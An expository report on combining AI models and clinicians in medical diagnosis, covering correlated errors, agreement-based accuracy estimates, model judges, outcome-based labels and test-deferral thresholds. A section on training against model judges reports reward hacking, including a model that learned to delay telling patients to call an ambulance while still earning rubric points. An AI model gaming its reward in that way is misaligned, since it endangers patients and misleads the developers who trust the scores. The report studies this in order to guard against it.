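Berger and colleagues reconstructed the procedure from ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Four of the datasets were medical, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy, and the rest covered other subjects, including deepfakes and hotel reviews. Overall, the procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide. People who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas tie-breakers who had not seen the AI's answer chose the same one 71% of the time.

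That comparison is with people who had the AI's advice, but a hospital with a very good model would want a comparison with the model alone. Where the AI alone did better than people with its advice, the tree narrowed the gap. In the hotel-review task, the AI was 87% accurate at spotting fake reviews and people were 51% accurate. By the formula, adding two such people to the AI would lower its accuracy to about 69%.

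Most diagnoses are not yes-or-no questions, which makes them harder to pool. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians and asked five language models for similar lists. Software matched every entry to a code in a standard medical vocabulary, so that two names for one disease counted as the same answer. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. The researchers then weighted the points by how accurate the physicians as a group, or the particular model, had been on other cases.

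The five models pooled outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding one physician's list still improved the results of every model and of the five-model group. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician had named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place, and groups of five physicians had named it in 55% to 65%. So even for the model that missed the fewest diagnoses, a single physician had named the missing one in at least a tenth of all cases.

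Adding physicians helped the best model least, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier. A current model leaves fewer gaps for a physician to fill, and these results don't show whether physicians would still fill a third of them. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over ordinary ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. In a more recent study of real paediatric cases, the models again beat the clinicians and the two combined did best, according to AlphaGalileo's *Pediatric Investigation Study Finds AI and Clinicians Together Improve Pediatric Diagnosis*.

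### When judges fail together

The calculations so far assume that judges make their mistakes independently, but judges who read the same file often don't, because a misleading scan or a missing test result misleads all of them. Suppose each of the five clinicians is still right 80% of the time, but all five are wrong on the same 15% of cases. On the other 85%, each is right about 94% of the time, so their majority is almost never wrong. Overall, the majority is right about 85% of the time, compared with 94% if all their mistakes were independent.

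Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise the panel's accuracy above 85%, because they would all fail on the same 15% of cases. A hospital that replaced its 90% accurate model with this panel would go from 100 mistakes per 1,000 patients to about 150. The hospital could not detect these shared errors by looking for split votes, because the judges all give the same wrong answer in those cases.

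Real judges share some of their errors, but not all. In a cancer diagnosis experiment reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority voting raised this to 70.5%, but it would have reached 75.6% if their errors had been independent, so shared errors removed about two thirds of the possible gain. Participants who had AI help during the task shared fewer errors, which suggests that a shared tool doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike.

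People and models also share errors. In the study by Berger and colleagues, tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when they settled disagreements in which the AI was correct, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong, slightly worse than chance. They had not seen the AI's answer, so they could not have copied it. The same cases were difficult for both. The tree was still more accurate overall than people with advice because the AI was right 77% of the time, but on the cases the AI got wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse than they did.

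Models appear to share more errors with one another than with people. Zöller and colleagues compared the first-choice diagnoses of models from five developers. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. A second model is therefore likely to be a less independent check than a physician, even if it is more accurate.

Pooling models can nevertheless help. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), groups of three models had the correct diagnosis among their top five in 75.3% of cases, compared with an average of 59.0% for single models. But a hospital would buy the best model available, so a group should be compared with that model. When Zöller and colleagues counted only first-place diagnoses, all five models together did about as well as the best one alone.

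Some panels consist of a single model answering several times. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach against a Delphi study, in which anonymous experts answer questions, see the group's replies and answer again until they converge. Twenty-four experts had reached consensus on 141 of 180 questions about the future of AI in pathology. The researchers asked three older models the same questions five times each, and every model reached consensus on more of them than the experts had. Most of the questions concerned the year 2030, so no one could check the answers. Pantanowitz and colleagues acknowledge that five replies from one model are five samples of one opinion. Agreement among the replies therefore shows little beyond the model's consistency.

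Assigning roles changes this less than it might seem. In *AI Consilium* by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), each of eight models played a whole team of specialists who wrote separate opinions and then revised a joint report. The joint reports scored higher than the lead specialist's first opinion on all five criteria applied to both, but the choice of model mattered more than whether its answers followed a set structure. Discussion also uses more computing, which can improve answers on its own. Bokov and colleagues warn against treating consensus as a measure of quality and cite evidence that pressure to agree can silence a member who is right.

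### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If a hospital knew how often each judge was wrong, and which judges tended to be wrong on the same cases, it could weight their opinions accordingly. Measuring this normally requires cases with known answers, but statisticians have developed ways to estimate accuracy without them. Dawid and Skene (1979) did so for several clinicians rating the same patients, and Hui and Walter (1980) for two diagnostic tests used in two populations with different rates of disease.

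A simplified version with three judges shows how this works. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the shares of yes-or-no cases that the judges get right, and assume that each is equally accurate on ill and healthy patients. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent given the truth, judges 1 and 2 agree in a share of cases

A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

which rearranges to 2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1). The other two pairs give similar equations, and solving the three together gives

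(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

The right-hand side contains only agreement rates, which anyone can count. If every pair agrees on 68% of cases and the judges do better than chance, each judge must be right 80% of the time.

The first equation multiplies the judges' accuracies together, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent. If three judges are each right 80% of the time but all fail together on 15% of cases, any two of them agree on about 91% of cases. The formula then puts each judge's accuracy at 95%, because it counts their shared mistakes as evidence of skill.

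The error won't show up in the data, because three unknowns can always be made to fit three rates of agreement like these. Hui and Walter's method has the same weakness, because it fits six unknowns to six observed frequencies. More judges make it possible to model some of the dependence, but only with assumptions about which judges share errors, or with some known answers.

The formula can also rank the judges backwards. If two models agree with each other on 90% of cases and each agrees with a physician on 75%, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 95% for each model and 78% for the physician. But the same agreement rates would arise if the physician were always right and the models were each wrong on 25% of cases, mostly the same ones.

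Many studies simply take the majority opinion of an expert panel as the reference standard. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that experts' scores against such a standard depend on how much the panel agreed. They took 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists and compared the majority label with the readings of three other radiologists. The other radiologists matched the label about 95% of the time when the panel was unanimous, but 63% of the time, little better than guessing, when it split three to two.

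Contested images can therefore make a poor reader look as good as an expert. For devices such as tubes and pacemakers, Elangovan and colleagues used the F1 score, which penalises both missed findings and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On unanimous images, radiologists scored 0.98 and two leading models scored more than 0.22 lower. On images where the vote split three to two, the radiologists fell to 0.72 while the models stayed at around 0.76. A developer who tested only on those split images would conclude that the models had overtaken radiologists.

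Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how much the panel agreed. This works well for a pacemaker, which is easy to see on an X-ray. But if a disease barely shows, five radiologists looking at the same X-ray may all agree and still be wrong.

### Model judges

Clinicians cannot read everything that medical models write, so developers use model judges. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 134 studies that used model judges, 54 of which concerned decisions about patients' care.

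In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) make the best case for model judges. They collected 9,217 scores from seven studies in which 11 physicians graded answers by 160 clinicians and nine models. They then trained Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, to predict the physicians' scores. The resulting model, PrecepTron, needed scored answers from only 2 to 46 cases per task.

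The table shows how often each judge's score came close to the physicians' score, meaning within one point on a five-point scale or within 10% of the maximum. The frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5) received the published rubric but no training on the scores.

| Task | Physicians with one another | Best frontier model | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing NEJM cases | 92% | 87% | 92% |
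| Emergency patients in Boston | 88% | 91% | As high as physicians or higher |
| Written consultation notes | 77% | 82% | As high as physicians or higher |
| Older diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% | 61% |
| Treatment planning | 95% | 84% | Lower than physicians |

No frontier model was reliable on every task. On the older diagnostic cases, Gemini came close to the physicians' score 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. Averaging the three gave 44%, so a hospital would have done better using Gemini alone. PrecepTron was more consistent, and it reproduced the main findings of five published studies, including Brodeur and colleagues' study of emergency patients, without any new human grading.

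That makes PrecepTron a cheap and consistent substitute for a particular panel of physicians, but it also reproduces the panel's mistakes. Buckley and colleagues say that it repeats a study's standard of evaluation and does not judge the cases afresh. This limitation matters in their own experiment, in which GPT-5 received only the opening words of each case and PrecepTron graded its answers. With about 40 words or fewer, GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis among its top ten in 42% of NEJM cases but ranked it first in only 12%.

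GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available marks on four of five treatment-planning questions after reading a similarly short extract. The questions come from the set of cases on which o1-preview had outscored physicians by 55 points. Buckley and colleagues suspect that such rubrics reward good guesses and that the wording of the questions gives away key details. PrecepTron made these tests practical, because no panel would have graded thousands of partial cases, but its grades don't measure whether any of the plans would have helped a patient.

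Model judges have also done well on some narrower tasks. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge for Evaluating Perioperative* reports on 1,285 exchanges in which an AI assistant answered patients' questions about their surgery at the Mayo Clinic. The judge put 93.1% of them in the same category as physicians did and identified about 90% of the answers that physicians had marked as wrong.

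Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a much worse result from Gershon and colleagues' evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. The model judges agreed with physicians when both used a graded safety scale. But when the judges had to give a simple pass or fail, they passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A pass from such a judge barely lowers the chance that an answer is unsafe. If 10% of all answers are unsafe, and the judge passes 89% of those and every safe one, 9% of the answers that pass are still unsafe.

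Overall agreement can hide this kind of failure. In an example by Abou Mrad and colleagues, clinicians rate 5 of 100 notes as unsafe. A judge that passes every note agrees with the clinicians on 95 of them, and so does a judge that flags all five unsafe notes and five safe ones, but only the second is useful as a safety check. In an earlier poster about PANDA, a chatbot for paediatric protocols, Gershon, Ben-Shlomo and Yitzhaki reported that judges' grades correlated reasonably well with doctors' on 51 queries. Readers can infer little from such a correlation about how many dangerous answers a judge lets through.

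Not all model judges reach 89% to 100%. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* tested model judges on chatbot replies to users at risk of suicide, and they caught 77% to 85% of the replies that clinicians agreed had a high potential for harm. The judges' instructions may explain part of the difference. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of software that writes clinical notes, in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital therefore can't rely on a judge's results from a different task, or even a different prompt.

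Model judges have particular trouble noticing omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a note that leaves out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. They cite Fox and colleagues (2026), who removed facts from clinical notes and tested eight judge designs. The judges easily detected added or altered facts, but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. Telling them to check for completeness didn't help. Having the judge check the note for each fact in the transcript, one at a time, improved detection, but only partly.

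DeLucia and colleagues (2026) found something similar in answers written for patients. Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they rarely named the same omission. Counting only the verdicts would have recorded these cases as successes.

Using several model judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Gershon and colleagues' paediatric study, panels of different models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did. *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries* also reports that a group of judges failed to beat the best single one. The judges in the paediatric study agreed with one another more than with physicians, which makes the physician look like the weakest judge if accuracy is estimated from agreement alone. Agreement rates can't show which side was right, and the physicians' ratings are the only evidence in this study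 that the answers were unsafe.

In *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, no judge could grade a model from its own developer, and a stronger model settled disputes over critical items. The first precaution guards against favouritism, which Buckley and colleagues looked for and did not find. Neither precaution catches a mistake that every judge makes, because the judges then agree and there is no dispute to settle. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians to review some of the cases on which the judges agree.

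### Training a model to please its judge

A judge's blind spot does limited damage when developers only use its scores to measure a model, but once they use the scores to improve the model, the blind spot affects what the model becomes. Suppose a company tries fifty prompts for its note-writing software and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If the judge gives tidy notes higher scores and can't detect a missing chest-pain instruction, prompts that produce notes without it lose no points, and may gain some if the notes are tidier. Random errors in the judge's scores tend to cancel out over many notes, but a consistent preference doesn't, so the selection will favour whichever prompt benefits most from it.

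Training does the same thing more thoroughly, because the model produces many answers and shifts towards those that earn the highest reward. The judge's score can keep rising while the quality of care stays the same or falls, which machine-learning researchers call reward hacking. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that no one has to intend it. A team that compares versions by their scores and keeps the winner is already selecting for whatever the judge scores highly.

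They cite two studies in which this happened with medical rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one rated its answers as less factually correct. Liu and colleagues (2026) used a reward that added up points for each rubric item. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call an ambulance, and recover the points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. Both studies are preprints, and neither measured harm to patients.

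In a study by Afrasyab (2026), a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points as scored by one model judge, but by only 13.1 points as scored by a judge from another model family. The same prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model, so anyone choosing by the judge's safety score alone would have adopted a prompt that made diagnosis less accurate.

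For this reason, Abou Mrad and colleagues ask for an independent clinical test of every change based on a judge's scores. The test should compare the new version with the old one on cases the developers have never used. The assessors should have had no part in building the judge or choosing the new version, and they shouldn't know which system wrote each answer or how the judge scored it. The developers should state in advance what result would be acceptable. If they use the results to revise the system further, they need new cases for the next test.

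A second model judge wouldn't satisfy this, since it may miss the same errors as the first. In one review of 49 healthcare studies that used model judges, 13 involved no human experts in validating the judges. Abou Mrad and colleagues examined clinical models trained on judges' scores and found no prospective comparison with a model trained on clinicians' labels that used clinical measures independent of the judge. They propose such a comparison for any developer who claims that a judge's labels can replace clinicians' labels without loss.

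Their test does not settle what the assessors should measure. For written answers, Abou Mrad and colleagues treat careful review by clinicians as the best available truth, so an independent test of a note may still depend on opinion. Like g-AMIE's reviewers, the assessors can check a note against the transcript but must rely on their own judgement to assess a diagnosis. Developers of surgical risk calculators had an easier task. One calculator used the records of 1,414,006 patients, and its developers could compare each prediction with whether the patient had died or had a complication.

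## Tests, pathology and outcomes as the check

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, want developers to train and test medical AI far more often on what happened to real patients, the kind of evidence that the developers of the surgical risk calculator had. They argue that developers now treat human opinion as the truth even where better evidence exists. If a clinician's judgement defines the right answer, a model is marked wrong whenever it picks up something the clinician missed. That makes it hard to build or recognise a model that surpasses every expert.

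They compare the situation with medicine before the 1990s reforms, when too many decisions rested on individual experts' opinions and too many trials measured laboratory values instead of whether patients lived longer. Doctors now learn partly by seeing what happens to their patients during years of supervised hospital work. Most medical models have no equivalent experience and learn from publications, guidelines and examination questions, and sometimes from patients' notes and scans. Kaul and Khurshid surveyed general medical models and found that only a few small ones learned from records that link treatments to later outcomes. Those models process sequences of coded medical events instead of language.

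Kaul and Khurshid examined a recent systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, 789 of which at least nominally concerned treatment. Of those 789, 702 (89%) used guidelines or human opinion as the right answer. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable tests of treatment decisions that involved real outcomes.

### Agreement without an answer key

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, shows how little we can learn from such scores. It pairs health questions and conversations with clinicians' criteria for a good answer, and GPT-4.1 grades each answer against those criteria. To check the grader, OpenAI's researchers also had clinicians label a large set of answers, and concluded that GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another.

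For 5,105 of these answers, the criterion was factual accuracy. GPT-4.1 and two clinicians labelled each one, and Kaul and Khurshid counted the combinations.

| GPT-4.1: is the answer accurate? | The two clinicians | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both yes | 3,175 |
| Yes | One yes, one no | 1,050 |
| Yes | Both no | 246 |
| No | Both yes | 221 |
| No | One yes, one no | 208 |
| No | Both no | 205 |

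Based on these counts, GPT-4.1 agreed with a clinician 78.5% of the time on average, and the two clinicians agreed with each other 75.4% of the time. By that measure, GPT-4.1 is as good a grader as a clinician.

Suppose the label is right in the 3,380 cases where GPT-4.1 and both clinicians agree, and GPT-4.1 is wrong in every other case. GPT-4.1 is then 66.2% accurate. The clinicians' labels are 87.7% accurate (Kaul and Khurshid give 87.6%), because both clinicians are right in the 467 cases where they jointly contradict GPT-4.1, and one of them is right in each of the 1,258 cases where they split. If GPT-4.1 is instead right in every case, the clinicians' accuracy drops to 78.5%. The table is the same either way, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether GPT-4.1 is much less accurate than the clinicians or always right.

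Neither extreme is likely. Applying the formula for estimating accuracy from agreement to these counts gives an accuracy of about 90% for GPT-4.1 and about 86% for each clinician. This holds only if the three make their mistakes independently, and graders who learned the same outdated fact will share some mistakes. Both extremes also assume that unanimous labels are correct. If a tenth of them were wrong, all four accuracy figures would fall by almost seven points without any change in the table.

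The clinicians may be repeating guidelines rather than contributing their own experience. Kaul and Khurshid examined a newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, and traced about 86% of the clinicians' criteria on clinical facts and decisions directly to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies find that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time when treating patients. The two percentages measure different things, and some of the departures in practice are mistakes. Still, the gap suggests that clinicians grading an abstract case rely on documents that they would sometimes set aside for a real patient.

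### Documents as the answer key

Using the documents directly has its own problems. Two recent benchmarks took their right answers from drug labels approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Kaul and Khurshid tested one benchmark's automatic checks on the published case of a 28-year-old woman who had been in hospital nine times in a year with pancreatitis. Genetic testing found a variant in one copy of CFTR, the gene behind cystic fibrosis. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a drug that acts on the CFTR protein, and the pancreatitis resolved.

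Kaul and Khurshid turned this into a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was that ivacaftor is effective, with low certainty. They then gave Google's Gemini the drug label and asked it to check the wrong answer, "ineffective". Gemini marked that answer correct and the alternatives wrong. A label lists the uses the regulator has approved, and this woman's condition was not among them. In some fields, though, unapproved uses account for 30% to 80% of prescribing.

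Given the case report, Gemini could reason about the case and chose the correct answer. It still chose "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol, so the report had not simply led it to treat ivacaftor as always effective. Pharmacists also verify the benchmark's questions, and they might have caught the problem with this one. One recovery is also a weak basis for an answer key, since nobody knows what would have happened to the woman without the drug.

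In the other example, an 87-year-old woman with heart disease had swollen legs, a side effect of her diltiazem. The furosemide she was taking for the swelling was making her low potassium worse. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, cut the furosemide and simplified her tablets, and both the swelling and the heart condition improved. OpenEvidence, a service that answers doctors' questions from guidelines and other medical literature, recommended more furosemide. Its answer followed heart failure guidelines, which rarely cover how to trace a symptom back through a chain of prescriptions.

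The physician did better than the AI in this case, so the example supports judging treatments by patient outcomes but does not support removing the physician.

### How far the argument reaches

Kaul and Khurshid propose training models on long-term patient records and testing whether they can predict the results of completed randomised trials. They distrust clinical opinion about treatment partly because a clinician who gives a drug never sees how the same patient would have done without it. Patient records don't show this either. If doctors give a drug mostly to their sickest patients, the records will show that people who take it die sooner, and a model may wrongly predict that the drug causes deaths. Randomised trials can expose that mistake because chance decides who gets the drug.

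Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that trials have flaws too. Some are too small, lose patients before they finish, or admit only people healthier than those in an ordinary clinic. They argue that these features are known in advance, so a model can learn how a trial's design distorts its result and allow for it. They also argue that trials can show more than average effects, because data on individual participants can support conclusions about subgroups and, under stronger assumptions, about single patients.

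On privacy, Kaul and Khurshid reply that developers already train on sensitive notes and images, and that treatment effects are properties of groups, which existing methods can study without exposing individuals. They concede that most databases of patient records are not ready for large-scale training and that the change could take years. Others object that no hospital will deploy a model that departs from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid argue that models should do more than follow guidelines, because much of the evidence behind them is disputed, and that medical AI should eventually help write them.

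Kaul and Khurshid's argument concerns how developers train and evaluate models. They don't discuss who should receive a case that a model defers, and they would keep human opinion for judging qualities such as empathy and for evaluating intermediate steps, including many diagnostic ones. A hospital could therefore accept their whole argument and still send its difficult cases to a clinician.

### Whether human judgement sets a ceiling

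Two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by trial and error, make a more general version of the argument. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to rewarding a system according to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a proposed action before anyone knows its consequences. They argue that a system trained this way meets an "impenetrable ceiling" because it cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals from the system's environment, such as a patient's resting heart rate or hours of sleep.

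People can also supply grounded rewards. If a patient takes a recommended drug and reports that the headache is still there, the report measures the effect of the advice. An expert who reads the same advice and approves of it hasn't measured anything about the patient. A check is anchored in reality because it comes after the consequence, even if it consists of someone's words.

Silver and Sutton's best examples come from fields where results can be checked quickly. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, started with around a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more, which a formal proving system checked. Medicine has no checker like that, and Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials cannot happen overnight.

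A model can outperform the people it learned from, so the claim of an impenetrable ceiling goes too far if it means otherwise. The studies in *Science* found that models trained largely on human writing diagnose better than individual physicians. One explanation is that when a model learns from many doctors, their scattered mistakes cancel out, so it can be more accurate than any one of them. But a model trained on doctors' labels also learns the mistakes they share, as if they were correct. The ceiling therefore depends on these shared mistakes, and developers can raise it by taking labels from a source other than doctors' opinions.

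Screening programmes usually look for diabetic macular oedema, a sight-threatening swelling at the centre of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. The photographs are flat, so specialists have to infer swelling from other signs. Varadarajan and colleagues (2020) labelled the photographs with the results of three-dimensional retinal scans, which measure thickness directly, and trained a model to predict those results from the photographs. The model found 85% of cases and correctly cleared 80% of eyes without swelling. Retinal specialists reading the photographs found 82% to 85% of cases but correctly cleared only 45% to 50% of eyes without swelling.

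Among 1,000 people without the swelling, the specialists would refer 500 to 550 for further investigation, and the model would refer 200. If the developers had used the specialists' readings as labels, a model that matched them perfectly would also have referred 500 to 550 and scored 100%. The photographs contained information that specialists didn't know how to use.

Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. Radiologists grade the severity of arthritis on a standard scale, but patients from disadvantaged groups report more pain than others with the same grade. One possible explanation was that the additional pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, whereas the model's predictions accounted for 43%, so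 much of the unexplained pain did correspond to something visible on the X-ray. A pain label has a weakness that a retinal scan lacks, because a model could pick up a feature of the image that accompanies pain without causing it. Still, checking whether radiologists agreed with each other would not have revealed that their scale was missing something.

Developers have since applied the same approach to the heart. They train models to read electrocardiograms, using labels from ultrasound scans instead of cardiologists' readings.

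### The fair umpire

Even after the label is changed, it is hard to show that the new model is better if the accepted standard defines the truth, because every disagreement then counts against the new model. Diagnostic researchers faced this problem long before language models. *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) proposed examining only the patients on whom the old and new tests disagree, and using a third source, the umpire, to judge which test was right. The umpire can be another test, a known cause of the disease, the patient's later course or the response to treatment. It may be imperfect, but it must distinguish ill from healthy patients to some degree and must not favour either test.

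Suppose a hospital runs both tests on 1,000 patients and they disagree about 100. When two yes-or-no tests agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the 100 disagreements. Say the new test is right in 70 of them. An umpire that is right 80% of the time, whichever test is correct, will agree with the new test in 56 of those 70 cases and, by mistake, in 6 of the other 30. The new test therefore wins 62 of the 100 disagreements and is correctly identified as the better test, even though the umpire is wrong about 20 patients.

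In general, if the new test is right in a share *p* of the disagreements and the umpire in a share *u*, the umpire sides with the new test in a share

pu + (1 − p)(1 − u).

If *u* is above one half, this exceeds one half exactly when *p* does. So an umpire that is barely better than chance works if there are enough disagreements.

Making a check fair to both the AI and the clinician is harder than making it accurate. The study of hybrid confirmation trees by Berger and colleagues suggests that a second clinician who reads the same file may not be neutral. The people who broke ties in that study sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and in 53% of those where it was wrong. At those rates, if the AI had been right in only 30% of the disagreements, they would still have sided with it 58% of the time and wrongly judged it the more accurate of the two. A laboratory test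 is less likely to be wrong about a patient merely because the file is misleading.

The method shows which of two judges is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is. In the example, a hospital that counted all 900 agreements as correct would estimate the new test's accuracy at 97%, even with a perfect umpire. If both tests were wrong about 50 of the 900, the true figure would be 92%. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of methods for evaluating tests without a gold standard, reports that researchers therefore generally advise against estimating accuracy by retesting only the disagreements. The hospital would also need to check some of the agreements, for example by auditing a random sample.

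HealthDay's *AI Better Assesses Heart Function From MRI Than Clinicians* (2026) reports that George Joy and colleagues tested whether an AI's measurements of ejection fraction predicted death better than clinicians' did among 27,382 patients over 5.6 years. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Clinicians measure it on a magnetic resonance scan by tracing the chamber's outline. Comparing the AI's tracings with the clinicians' would only show how well they match.

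The AI's measurement predicted deaths better than the clinicians' did. Adding it to the clinicians' measurement improved the prediction substantially, while adding the clinicians' measurement to the AI's improved it only slightly. The practical difference was small. The C index is roughly the share of pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk dies first. It was 0.033 higher for the AI, and only 0.004 higher after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

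Judging the measurements by how well they predicted death may not have been entirely fair to the clinicians. In ordinary care, a doctor who measures a low ejection fraction prescribes drugs that help patients live longer. The more accurately clinicians identified the patients at risk, and the better they treated them, the less their measurements would predict death. The AI's measurements would be less affected if no one had acted on them. Treatment could therefore account for some of the AI's small advantage, and a comparison based on death alone can't separate that effect from a difference in accuracy.

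### Deferring a case to a test

A hospital deciding about a patient today can't wait for the outcome, but it can often order a test. The case for checking an AI against the patient's actual condition is strongest here, because a test adds information that the existing record doesn't contain.

Suppose 100 patients have identical files and 30 of them have the disease. Neither a clinician nor a model can tell these patients apart from their files, so the best answer is "no disease" for all of them, which is wrong for 30. A test that detects 90% of ill patients and clears 95% of healthy ones is wrong about 3 of the 30 and 3 or 4 of the 70. Even a model that reads files better can't replace the test for these patients. A biopsy also provides information that the files lack, although a pathologist can misread it.

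The emergency study by Brodeur and colleagues suggests how much new information helps. Even the weaker of the two physicians did slightly better at admission, with examination findings and test results, than o1 did at triage without them.

Tests also cost money, take time and sometimes cause harm, so a hospital has to decide when one is worthwhile. Say that missing the disease costs 10 units, treating a healthy patient costs 2, and the test costs 0.3. The test is the one just described, and the doctor treats only if it is positive. For a patient with a 30% chance of disease, treating without a test has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. With the test, the expected loss is

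0.3 + (0.3 × 0.1 × 10) + (0.7 × 0.05 × 2) = 0.67,

where the second term is for ill patients the test misses and the third for healthy patients it wrongly flags. The test cuts the loss by more than half. At other probabilities the best choice changes.

| Chance of disease | Treat without testing | Do nothing | Test, and treat if positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.96 | **0.20** | 0.42 |
| 30% | 1.40 | 3.00 | **0.67** |
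| 80% | **0.40** | 8.00 | 1.12 |

At a 2% probability of disease, testing doubles the expected loss, because most of the burden of testing falls on healthy people. At 80%, the patient probably needs treatment, and a negative result would too often be wrong. With these numbers, testing is the best choice between about 4% and 55%. Pauker and Kassirer described such a pair of thresholds in 1980, and doctors have taught the idea ever since.

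The range depends heavily on the burden of the test. If the burden were 1.5 units instead of 0.3, perhaps because the test was a biopsy with a risk of serious bleeding, testing would not be the best choice at any probability. If that biopsy were the only test available, a patient whom a simple blood test could have helped might have no test worth doing, and the hospital would again have to rely on the model or on somebody's opinion.

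This gives the model a deferral rule for tests much like the one for clinicians. It estimates the probability of disease, compares the three expected losses and picks the option with the smallest. The rule fails when the estimate is wrong, and a confidently wrong model won't order the test that would expose its error. For example, if the model estimates a 2% chance of disease when the true chance is 30%, it advises against the test, and the patient's true expected loss is 3 instead of the 0.67 it would be with testing.

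Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 patients a 2% chance of disease, so none of them is tested. The estimate is right for 900 of them, but the other 100 belong to a group the model misjudges, and their true chance is 30%. The model's estimates imply 20 missed cases, but there will be 48, including 30 in the misjudged group. The hospital learns nothing about those 30 until they return with symptoms or turn up at another hospital. Overestimating the chance of disease does similar damage. If the model wrongly gives a patient an 80% chance, it recommends immediate treatment, and if the patient does well, everyone may credit the treatment.

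A clinician might catch some of these patients by noticing something that isn't in the file and insisting on a test. To find the rest, the hospital would have to test some patients regardless of the model's estimate. Better calibration, meaning more accurate probabilities, would also help. But a model can be well calibrated across all its patients and still be badly wrong about one group, and finding that group requires test results from patients the model rated low-risk.

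### Electrocardiograms confirmed by ultrasound

Cardiologists already use AI to choose patients for a more definitive test. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, is cheap and routine, but doctors can't reliably tell from it how well the heart pumps. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, can show this. Giving everyone an echocardiogram would cost too much, so an AI reads the ECGs and flags the patients who seem most likely to need one.

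EchoNext is a recent example. Researchers at Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian developed it to detect structural heart disease, such as weak heart muscle and faulty valves, and it now has FDA approval, according to Columbia University's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*. They trained it on more than 700,000 ECGs paired with echocardiograms. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors* reports that it scored 77% on a set of 3,200 ECGs, compared with 64% for cardiologists. Cardiologists who saw EchoNext's risk score reached 69%, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*.

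Given these figures, a cardiologist with only the ECG would be a poor check on EchoNext's flags, because he would be less accurate than the AI even after seeing its score. An echocardiogram can check a flag without relying on anyone's reading of the ECG. In a small pilot described by Medical Dialogues, 73% of the participants whom EchoNext rated as high-risk had previously unrecognised structural heart disease. For the other 27%, the flag was presumably a false alarm that led to an ultrasound scan.

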